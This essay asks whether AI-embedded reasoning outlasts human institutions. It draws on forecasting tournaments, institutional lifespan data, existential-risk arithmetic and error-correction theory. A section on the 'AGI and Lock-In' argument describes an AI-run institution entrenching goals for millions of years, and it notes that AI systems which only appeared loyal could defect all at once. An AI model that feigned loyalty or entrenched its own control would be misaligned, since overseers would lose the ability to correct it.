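# Whether reasoning built into AI systems lasts longer than human institutions

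## What the question asks and how durability can be measured

A society's reasoning capacity is its standing ability to forecast, weigh evidence, deliberate and use the results. Until recently, that ability depended entirely on trained people working under the rules of institutions such as intelligence agencies, statistical offices and central banks. AI systems now do some of the same work. Some writers expect the reasoning built into these systems to outlast any human institution, while others expect it to fail in ways that institutions do not.

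Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament that the British government opened in April 2020, is an example of the older arrangement. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies assign probabilities to questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date, or how far Arctic sea ice will retreat. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year, though only about 200 took part regularly in a given month.

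The bots that compete on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, are an example of the newer arrangement. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes separate tournaments for bots and professional human forecasters. The organisers gave the professionals a third of the bots' questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The professionals did better than the bots. The questions included what the average US gasoline price would be in April 2026 (it was $4.103 a gallon) and where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record (second or third). A ministry could put either question to its staff or to a machine.

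Such a bot has two layers, a language model and a scaffold. The model's competence lies in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with the file can copy exactly. The scaffold is software that makes the model search for news, split up a question and combine several answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and reports that 86% of the winning bot-makers in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts into one.

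Most users don't have a model's weights. They send questions to a provider, the company that runs the model and sells or grants access to it. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer publishes the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A provider can withdraw a closed model from all users at once, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

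People and bots both produce probabilities, so one yardstick fits both. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In August 2026 Good Judgment (2026), in *Superforecasting the Week Ahead*, reported that its superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, saw an 89% chance that the next UK general election would come in 2028 or later. That forecast can score in two ways:

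- Election in 2028 or later: (0.89 − 1)² = 0.012
- Election before 2028: (0.89 − 0)² = 0.792

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a confident mistake costs a great deal.

A good Brier score shows that a forecaster did well on a past set of questions. It doesn't show whether the forecaster will still exist, and still be good, in fifty years. Engineers call the first quality and the second reliability. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats quality as a snapshot taken when a product enters use, and reliability as the way quality changes over time. Durability is a question about reliability, but most published work on AI forecasting concerns quality.

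### Why duration matters

Much of the interest in very durable reasoning comes from the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Many writers in that field accept the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Few dispute that risk is unusually high today, but the claim that it will later fall drastically and permanently is controversial. This second claim matters a great deal because moderate risks compound. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every later century carried the same risk, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%.

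In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much a permanent fall in risk contributes to the case for preventing catastrophe. His starting model gives each century of human life a value v and a constant extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% a century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but the risk in later centuries stays at r, the gain is fv, whatever the value of r. A 10% cut is therefore worth a tenth of one century.

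A larger gain needs the risk to drop later. If the danger lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to a new level s, the term that matters in Thorstad's formula is

r(1 − r)^(N−1) · f · v(1 − s)/s

The first factors shrink exponentially as the dangerous period lengthens, and the last one is large only when s is tiny. With r at 20% and a 10% cut in this century's risk, the gain in centuries of human life comes to:

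| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text pairs the figure of 160 with a later risk of 0.1%, but the correct value according to his formula and table is 0.01%.) So the risk has to fall soon and then stay very low for thousands of centuries.

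Wisdom is a common answer to what could keep the risk down that long. The astronomer Carl Sagan, and Ord after him, held that human power has grown faster than human wisdom and that the danger will pass once wisdom catches up. Thorstad finds this "thin on details", and Jebari and Adler restate his complaint as one about an underspecified mechanism. Neither Sagan nor Ord explains much about what becoming wise consists of, why anyone should expect humanity to become much wiser, or how wisdom would cut risk so far. When Thorstad fills in the details himself, he finds the effect too small. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others into one actor, its leaders would answer for twenty times as many people. That might make safety twenty times as important to the decision-maker, which is orders of magnitude short of what the table requires. He doesn't think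 greater patience would solve the problem either, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. He also doubts that institutions founded today to fight existential risk will "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence".

Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote, though many believers in the hypothesis would now look to AI for the missing mechanism. *Duration of the time of perils*, a reference entry, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that the same AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years. This suggestion is specific, but it depends on many assumptions. David Bernard, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that a strong AI version of the hypothesis may need. These include that AI solves the other existential risks and keeps them solved indefinitely, and that the AI itself stays aligned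 indefinitely, meaning it keeps pursuing what people want from it. Jebari and Adler offer a rival mechanism that doesn't involve AI, a world system of governance that would end arms races between great powers.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* fairly objects that Thorstad's conclusion about the value of prevention requires near-zero future risk to be extremely unlikely, which is a very confident belief. But even if a safe future is more likely than his conclusion requires, the safety still has to last just as long. A better way around this duration requirement is to use good reasoning once to create something permanent. Shulman's list includes settlements in space and short local supply chains that could regrow after a disruption, and these might go on protecting people after the forecasters had gone. Where safety depends on continued good decisions, though, the capacity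 to make them has to last about as long as the safety does.

### Five parts that must all hold

"Wisdom" is too vague to measure. Reasoning capacity is easier to study in parts, each of which can fail while the others still work.

| Part | In a staffed forecasting unit | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Stored competence | Skills and memories of staff, training, files | Weights and scaffold |
| Means to run it | Salaries, offices, a mandate | Chips, electricity, engineers, money |
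| Fidelity to its purpose | Professional standards, independence | Training and instructions that keep the system on its stated task |
| Contact with current facts | Reporting, data, informants | Search, data feeds, newer training |
| Use by decision-makers | Access to ministers, and their trust | The same, plus willingness to rely on a machine |

Exact copying helps with the first row only. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a thief who steals a model's weights in a future where each answer takes a lot of computation. The thief would still have to pay for that computation, and running the model at the scale of today's leading systems would cost much more than training it had. An archive that kept the weights safe for a century would also have to pay for the computation to use them.

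The end of an American forecasting unit shows how hard it can be to tell which part has failed. ODNI (2025), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, announced a reorganisation on 20 August 2025 that abolished units including the Strategic Futures Group. The group was the long-range forecasting arm of the National Intelligence Council, and its main job was to write a "global trends" report every four years. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the group had neglected its purpose, and a draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards to push a political agenda. SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials gave The New York Times a different reason, which was that the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Fidelity failed first if the government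 is right, but if the former officials are right, the analysts were doing their job and use failed. Either way, the group lost its means, and its staff took whatever they knew about long-range forecasting with them when they left or moved to other desks.

AI is especially weak on contact with current facts. A bot whose weights were fixed last year has to look up last month's gasoline price, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports research in which repeated searching beat a single lookup. Use can fail much less visibly than it did in Washington. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, an account of a competition in which entrants turned forecasts into advice for ministers, describes an official who has 15 minutes to read the briefing paper and two days to settle on advice. An accurate forecast on page 40 wouldn't help that official, who doesn't have time to read that far.

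### Half-life and repair

Engineers call an arrangement a series system if it stops working as soon as any part does. According to NIST, if the parts fail independently, the system's chance of survival is the product of the parts' chances. Measuring durability also requires the hazard rate, the chance that something still working will fail in the next year.

Suppose each of the five parts has a hazard rate of 1% a year. This figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for any of the five. The chance that all five survive a given year is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The chance that they all survive t years is 0.95ᵗ, which falls to one half at a little under 14 years. So five parts that each have a half-life of 69 years make a capacity with a half-life of about 14 years. The chance that it survives a century unbroken is under 1%.

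If exact copying reduced the hazard rate of stored competence to zero and the other four parts stayed at 1%, the half-life would rise from 14 years to 17. A half-life of a thousand years would require a hazard rate of about one in 7,200 a year for each of the five parts. Because the durability of the weights settles only one of the five rows in the table, an argument that AI preserves reasoning for very long periods also has to cover the other four.

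The assumptions behind this calculation are all open to question. Hazard rates may rise or fall with age, and a part may wear down gradually without ever failing outright. The parts are also probably not independent, since a budget cut can take away staff, data and influence together. Bernard gives a similar warning about his 18 premises. Multiplying 75% confidence in each gives 0.56% for the whole, but he notes that the premises are correlated and that such long multiplications tend to mislead. For a series system, shared causes make the simple product too pessimistic. If a single event with a 1% yearly chance caused every failure of all five parts, the half-life would be 69 years again. For backup copies, shared causes make the simple product too optimistic. Two independent copies, each with a 1% yearly hazard rate, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years, but a common-cause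 failure could disable both once in 100 years.

The largest omission is repair. Governments rebuild agencies, and engineers restore software from backups. NIST warns against applying hazard rates to things that people repair, since the term covers only the first failure. A better measure for a repairable capacity is availability, the share of time for which it works:

availability = average working time / (average working time + average time to rebuild)

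Five parts that each have a 1% chance of failing per year give an average working time of about 20 years. (The average exceeds the half-life because a few runs last very long.) If rebuilding takes 2 years, availability is 20/22, or 91%. If it takes 20 years, because the experts have died or nobody remembers how to train new ones, availability is 50%. These figures are illustrative too, but they show that speed of recovery can matter as much as resistance to failure. A capacity that breaks every 20 years and takes 2 years to restore is available more of the time (91%) than one that breaks every 100 years and takes 20 years to restore (83%).

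The time to rebuild includes the time it takes someone to notice the failure. A closed office is obvious, but an AI system that has drifted from its purpose may go on producing fluent, confident answers. A fault that goes unnoticed for 18 years and takes 2 to fix counts as a 20-year rebuild.

Even 91% availability would be far too low for the purpose Thorstad examines. Suppose, again only for illustration, that risk is 0.01% a century while good reasoning is available and 20% a century when it is not. If the capacity is down 9% of the time, average risk is about 2% a century, and the 160 centuries in the corner of his table shrink to less than one. Real dangers might return more slowly, since treaties and safeguards do not lapse on the day the analysts leave. If they did return at once, the capacity could be down for no more than about one year in every two thousand to keep the risk from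 outages to 0.01% a century.

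## How long human institutions last and how they renew themselves

Forecasting offices are too few and too recent for good survival statistics. The closest substitutes are studies of national constitutions, listed companies and premodern states, which record when hundreds or thousands of them began and ended.

### Constitutions, companies and states

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton put the median lifespan of national constitutions at 19 years in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a figure often misquoted as an average. Their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years since 1789. Lifespans vary greatly by region. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones, who treats the 19 years as a prediction, counted observed lifespans and found that 95 constitutions from Western Europe, the United States and Canada lasted 43 years on average.

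In a 2007 draft of the paper, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and they treated ambitious executives as a principal threat. Some design features substantially lower the risk that a constitution dies. A constitution dies when its text is replaced, but judges and civil servants may carry on under the new one, so these lifespans probably understate how long a country's working skills last.

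The best-known estimate of how long companies last comes from *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which followed 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Leaving out companies that were still alive when the records ended gives a half-life of 7 years, which is too short because those companies include the longest-lived ones. Three methods that include them give half-lives between 10.5 and 12 years. An old company was about as likely to die in the next year as a young one.

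British data are similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* reports a steady half-life of about 10 years for listed companies between 1948 and 2018. Of 1,513 companies, 19 survived all 70 years, compared with about 12 expected from an exact 10-year half-life.

Few of these deaths were failures in the ordinary sense. In the North American data, mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of them, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for 8%. A buyer can keep a company's staff and methods, so the company's know-how may well last longer than its stock listing.

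Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age, but Scheffer's team found the rise in both of the databases it used, according to the website Resilience. The risk may have levelled off partly because the most fragile states had already ended by then.

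Age gives an institution little protection in its first two centuries. It barely protects companies, and premodern states became more fragile as they aged, although the risk stopped rising for the few that survived past two centuries.

### The very old exceptions

The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old, and the University of Bologna traces its origin to 1088. Both have replaced every member many times over. They are good evidence that an institution can last a thousand years, but they don't help much in estimating how often this happens. Universities and religious orders that closed are much easier to forget, and looking only at the survivors leads to overestimating the odds, an error called survivorship bias. A sound estimate for universities would require a list of every one founded before a date such as 1500, including those that failed.

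The company data had the same problem. Among firms already listed in 1950, even the shortest-lived lasted at least 19 years, which suggests that the early records left out many firms that had failed quickly. Daepp and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on data from 1975 onwards, and the half-lives changed by less than two years.

National constitutions give a rough base rate for how long institutions last. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 ever enacted, or 1.6%, had reached the age of 100. The true survival rate must be higher, because those written after 1914 could not yet have reached 100.

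When there are many institutions, some can grow old by luck. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if the world has 100 million companies with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. They noted that Japan and Europe have companies hundreds of years old, which conflicts with this result. But the rate of 0.1 matches the method that leaves out survivors. With 0.058, their estimate from one of the methods that include survivors, about 900 companies would reach 200.

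No such adjustment accounts for Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder that dated from AD 578. At either rate, the expected number of companies reaching even 1,000 years is effectively zero. Some institutions must therefore have had far lower hazard rates than the typical listed company, and it is reasonable to ask what they did differently. (Kongo Gumi went into liquidation in 2006, and another corporation bought its assets.)

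### ACE and the intelligence prediction market

The history of one forecasting programme shows which parts of a reasoning capacity tend to fail first. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It paid five university teams to compete in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme from 2011 to 2015, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The programme aimed to find the best ways to get probability estimates from a crowd and combine them. One early question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

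According to a federal case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day each team sent its forecasts to an independent evaluator, which compared them with the plain average of a separate group's forecasts. The official measure was the Brier score, added up over time. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) explains that a team therefore did best by moving quickly towards the right answer without becoming confident in a wrong one.

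The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, easily won IARPA's forecasting contest. IARPA had asked for an improvement of more than 50% over the benchmark, and the project achieved about 70%. Its best algorithms were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. They gave extra weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, for example from 70% to 90%. This can help because each person has only part of the evidence, so a plain average tends to be too cautious. A one-hour online class also made individual forecasters about 10% more accurate, and working in teams helped too.

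In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened their own prediction market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, on their classified network. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 60%. This market used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that it collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

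The Good Judgment Project beat this market by 25–30%, according to Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The contest compared two crowds and two ways of pooling their judgments. People sometimes cite the result as proof that superforecasters are better than intelligence analysts, but Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has corrected this claim and says it has no data comparing individuals from the two groups.

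Researchers also dispute whether the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market. Experienced analysts who had not traded on the market turned the reports' wording into probabilities. Samotin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the market was more accurate. *Too soon to tell* (2019) replies that the market's users had chosen to take part and may have been unusually good at the task. They also received clear feedback on their accuracy, while report writers often work to a deadline with no chance to update their forecasts. ACE beat its benchmark, which is much firmer evidence because IARPA set the target and the scoring in advance.

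Accuracy did the market little good. One of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it in its whole lifetime. None of their 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to put results from ACE-style polls into a finished report. The National Intelligence Council agreed to run the market and later handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that operating a mature system fell outside a research agency's mandate. Funding ran out in 2020. (Perry World House's table of forecasting programmes, published two years later, still gives no closing year for the market.)

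When asked how a forecasting programme could become permanent, 60% of the interviewees raised bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any office responsible for the tools. Fifty-six percent raised decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities, 48% thought that too few people knew how accurate the tools were, and only 8% mentioned difficulty of use. Many gave more than one reason. The sample is small, and the researchers found participants through earlier forecasting projects, academic contacts and referrals, so the percentages are a rough guide to what insiders believe.

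It helps to take skill, money and use one at a time:

- **Skill** survived. Good Judgment still employs the methods, and agencies circulated the project's training module among their analysts.
- **Funding** ended, but only after ten years in which no operational office had taken lasting responsibility for the market.
- **Use** never properly began, which left nobody with a strong reason to defend the budget.

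Other American programmes have been short-lived. Perry World House lists 11 that had closed by 2022, and their median life, counted from opening year to closing year, was four years. Most were research projects, which are supposed to end, but Perry World House complains that almost none went from successful experiment to permanent service.

A later platform lasted longer by changing hosts. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and in February 2024 became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025 RAND still wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). By August 2026 the initiative had closed and its website was a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people. It no longer takes new questions, though researchers can still study the 298 that were scored.

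### How institutions outlive their members

The strongest argument that institutions last is that they don't depend on keeping any particular person. They replace people a few at a time, so those who stay can teach those who arrive.

Recruitment is the first requirement, and it is difficult. Four of the five ACE teams struggled to find and keep enough forecasters, although the work took only about an hour a week. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, yet many spent dozens of hours a week on it. According to the federal case study, they did so because they received regular feedback on their accuracy and the best forecasters were publicly recognized.

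Apprenticeship then has to pass on what the recruits need to know. Some of this fits into a one-hour class, but much of it comes from practice. A simple model shows why teaching alone is not enough. Let sₙ be the skill of the nth generation of staff, with the founders at 1. If each generation passes on a share f of its skill, and the next one adds an amount g from its own experience, then

sₙ₊₁ = f·sₙ + g

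Suppose skill starts at 1 and teaching passes on 95% of it to each generation (f = 0.95). If members learn nothing new from results (g = 0), skill falls to 0.36 after 20 generations and keeps falling. If each generation adds 0.05, skill stays at 1, and if it adds 0.06, skill climbs towards 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they show that an institution can survive imperfect teaching as long as its members keep learning from results. Forecasters have an advantage because they can eventually compare their forecasts with what happened.

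Written rules reduce how much each generation has to remember. Perry World House describes how standards for American intelligence analysis rose and fell through the twentieth century with what policymakers wanted. A directive has set those standards since 2007, and its 2015 edition assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55–80%). Perry World House considers that range too wide, but new analysts can look it up.

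Rules also go out of date, so a lasting institution needs a way to reinterpret or amend them. The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution mainly to how easy it is to change. Premodern states are a looser parallel. A member of Scheffer's team, quoted by the University of Exeter, says the societies that came through crises "had to reinvent themselves in the process". But an institution can lose its reasoning capacity as it changes. If a forecasting office became a press office, any of these datasets would still count it as a survivor.

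Legal standing lets an organisation own property, employ people and keep its obligations when its directors leave. The prediction market had no legal standing of its own. It was a project inside other people's offices, and it ended when none of them would take it on.

Public legitimacy can matter more than all of this. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, was developing a market for trading on political events. Controversy over betting on national security ended the project that year, before any trading had begun and before anyone could measure the market's accuracy.

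### What an AI system has, lacks and could borrow

| Means of renewal | Position of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Its weights do not retire, but the engineers who run it do |
| Apprenticeship | None while the weights stay fixed; developers can train a successor on newer results |
| Written rules | It has these, as instructions from its developer and operator |
| Reinterpretation | It can apply a rule to a new case, but has no recognised authority to amend the rule |
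| Legal standing | None of its own; it relies on the company or agency that runs it |
| Public legitimacy | It borrows this from the office that puts its name to the advice |

In the model above, fixed weights have an f of 1 and a g of zero, so they lose nothing and learn nothing between generations. This makes them better than a badly taught human staff but worse than one that learns from its mistakes.

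AI's clearest advantage is in recruitment. An AI system can update every forecast every day without getting bored, so it would have solved the recruitment problem that troubled four of the five ACE teams. It would not have saved the intelligence prediction market, where hardly anyone read the forecasts that thousands of people made. Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles in government.

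Of all the things an AI system borrows from human institutions, legal standing most limits how long it can last. A system that depends on a listed company may end when the company does, and listed companies have a half-life of about 10 years. The risk is lower than that figure suggests, because a buyer may keep the system running after a merger. A university or public foundation might be a more stable host, and it could hold its own copy of an open-weight model. But then the system would last because a human institution did, which weakens the claim that it will outlast such institutions.

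An AI system could borrow an amendment procedure more easily. Its host could name a body with the power to change the system's instructions, require that body to give reasons for each change, and keep every earlier version. Staff turnover would then be less likely to lead to an unnoticed change of purpose.

Demand from decision-makers is harder to arrange. Many of Samotin's interviewees thought a forecasting tool needs a senior "champion" who asks to see its results, but champions leave office. A rule would last longer, and 60% of the interviewees would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared analysts would follow such a rule only as a formality.

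## The case that AI can preserve reasoning for very long periods

An AI system that relies on a company or ministry to run it will probably not outlast that organization by much. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider an institution made up entirely of AI systems, which do all the work that keeps it going. They argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Shulman has also suggested that AI could enforce treaties for billions of years.

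Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well as people can. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society has become very unlikely to change. The three researchers claim that AGI would make lock-in technologically feasible. They say much less about whether it is likely. When a reader questioned whether it was desirable, Riedel replied that they mostly argue for "just its technological feasibility".

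They are mainly interested in values, such as those of a religion or a political movement, rather than in forecasting. The argument is still relevant to reasoning capacity. They propose to preserve a whole mind that can judge new cases, and an institution that could not forecast or weigh evidence would have little chance of defending itself for a million years.

### From a stored mind to a lasting institution

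The argument starts with preserving judgment. Written rules leave gaps, and the people who wrote them eventually die. A judge who applies Norway's 1814 constitution to a modern case can't ask its framers what they would have thought. A digital mind could answer such questions for as long as somebody kept the file and could run it. It might be a brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person would. It might also be an AI system that people had trained and tested until they trusted its judgment.

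Digital error correction keeps the file intact by storing data or running computations redundantly, so that a machine can detect and repair random faults. Copies in many places protect the file against fires, earthquakes and careless deletion. According to Finnveden and colleagues, with both in place, only a worldwide catastrophe or the deliberate action of an intelligent being could interrupt the institution.

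A stored file can't act, so the argument also depends on AI systems that run the institution. They would manufacture chips, generate electricity, guard the archive and make decisions. They would have to be aligned with the institution's goals, or they would threaten it. The institution would also have to be powerful enough to defend itself against outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that the world's main economic and military powers might set it up together and give it the means to do so.

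An AI institution that acted on its own forecasts would avoid the problem that ended the American intelligence prediction market, whose forecasts hardly anyone used. But people would no longer make the decisions. An AI system that only advised a human government could still be ignored, so the argument only partly applies to it.

### Why earlier institutions ended

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies as they were, but none has managed it for long. Finnveden and colleagues attribute these failures to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion.

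Ageing and death are the easiest causes of change for AI to remove. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, gives the example of North Korea. The regime tried to keep its ideology intact from one leader to the next, but the leaders differed in personality, health and competence. A digital mind doesn't age, so the same mind could stay in office indefinitely.

Rebellion has always been possible because rulers need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If aligned AI systems did all of this work, an institution would not need the cooperation of anyone who might want to overthrow it. This argument depends entirely on the AI systems actually being aligned. If they only appeared loyal, the institution could lose its whole workforce at once.

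New technology upsets societies by changing who has power and what people want. This could end if a dominant institution controlled research, or if technology matured to the point where few disruptive discoveries remained. Foreign intervention is the hardest of the four dangers to remove, because better software doesn't eliminate rivals. It stops being a danger only if no outsider is strong enough to attack, or if the rivals reach a lasting agreement.

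Finnveden and colleagues think stability could plausibly take much less deliberate effort than this. Values might become stable by default if technology matured, people stopped dying of old age, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and AI systems were equally competent whatever their goals. The last condition would mostly stop some values from outcompeting others.

### The arithmetic of error correction

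The simplest form of error correction is a majority vote. Suppose n copies of a system each have an independent chance p of giving the wrong answer, where n is odd and there are only two possible answers. The majority is wrong if more than half of the copies are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. If p is 1%, the chance that exactly two of three copies are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³. A majority of three therefore has about a 0.03% chance of failing.

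| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 7 | 0.00003% |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 30, so a modest amount of redundancy can greatly reduce failures, provided that the copies fail independently.

One reader asked how much redundancy it would take to keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years. Finnveden's rough calculation started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, which implies that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip.

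If the computer stores every bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value once a day, any one bit is almost certain to survive. But a petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million of them would still go wrong. With five copies of every bit, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error.

Protecting data from larger accidents, which could destroy every copy at a site, requires storing it at several sites. Finnveden assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and operators who replace a lost copy within a day. Under these assumptions, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site holds the data at every moment for a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage per petabyte of data. A reader wondered whether this overhead would put a civilisation at a disadvantage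 against its rivals. Finnveden replied that the overhead would be small if only a few crucial files needed this protection.

These numbers are so good because of the daily repairs. If nobody repaired the five copies for a billion years, each bit would flip five or six times on average, and a majority vote would be no better than tossing a coin. The calculation therefore assumes a maintained archive, which Finnveden says needs a functioning civilisation to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware. It also assumes that no single event destroys all five sites.

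### Computing reliably with unreliable parts

Besides storage, running a mind takes an enormous number of operations, any of which can go wrong. But the hardware needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

To see why, suppose a task has T operations, and the operator wants the chance of any error in the whole task to stay below δ. The chance that a vote among n copies fails shrinks exponentially with n, roughly as e^(−cn), where c depends on how reliable each copy is. It is enough that

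T · e^(−cn) ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ (1/c) · ln(T/δ)

Take copies that are wrong 1% of the time and a target of less than a 1% chance of any error. The exact majority formula then gives these requirements:

- A million operations: 11 copies
- A trillion operations: 19 copies
- A million trillion operations: 27 copies

Each time the task gets a million times longer, it needs only eight more copies.

This calculation assumes that the vote-counting machinery never fails. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how a circuit could work if every gate, including those that check the others, sometimes gave the wrong output. The number of components in his first design grew exponentially. A better design used a restoring organ, which repeatedly corrects errors in redundant copies of a signal. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), for a circuit of N gates,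 von Neumann constructed another of on the order of N log N gates that computes the same thing, with a chance of error of the same order as that of a single gate.

Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, explains that von Neumann's argument for the logarithm was informal and that Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it. The logarithm is also a worst case. Pippenger had shown that almost all functions need only a constant multiple of the original hardware. Some do need the logarithm, and *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1990) proves this for the parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd. (Dobrushin and Ortyukov had claimed the same result in 1977, but their proof appears to be wrong.)

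Pippenger also describes a scheme, which he credits in essence to von Neumann, that keeps errors from building up. It alternates computing steps with correcting steps, and each correcting step combines three separately computed copies of a result. If every gate works 98.4% of the time, the chance that a signal is correct falls from 95.6% to 90% in a computing step, and the correcting step restores it to 95.6%. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, and the computation takes about twice as long as with perfect gates.

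Redundancy can make a system almost perfectly reliable only if its components are reliable enough. The scheme breaks down if gates work less than about 90.4% of the time, because the correcting steps can no longer undo the errors. Pippenger also proved that formulas built from these three-input gates can't compute reliably if the gates work two-thirds of the time or less. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes a similar threshold in von Neumann's original model.

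These theorems concern logic gates, but a recent experiment applied the same idea to a language model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they sampled answers from fresh calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, until one answer led every other by three votes. Each call included only the strategy, the current position and the previous move.

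If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, requiring a lead of k votes gives the right result with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The model got roughly one answer in a thousand wrong. Without voting, it would have had almost no chance of finishing. With a required lead of three votes, the formula gives about one wrong move in a billion, or a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole solution. The system solved the puzzle without an error. As in von Neumann's case, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

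Meyerson and colleagues also found that the model's errors were not fully independent. Some steps were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, they discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

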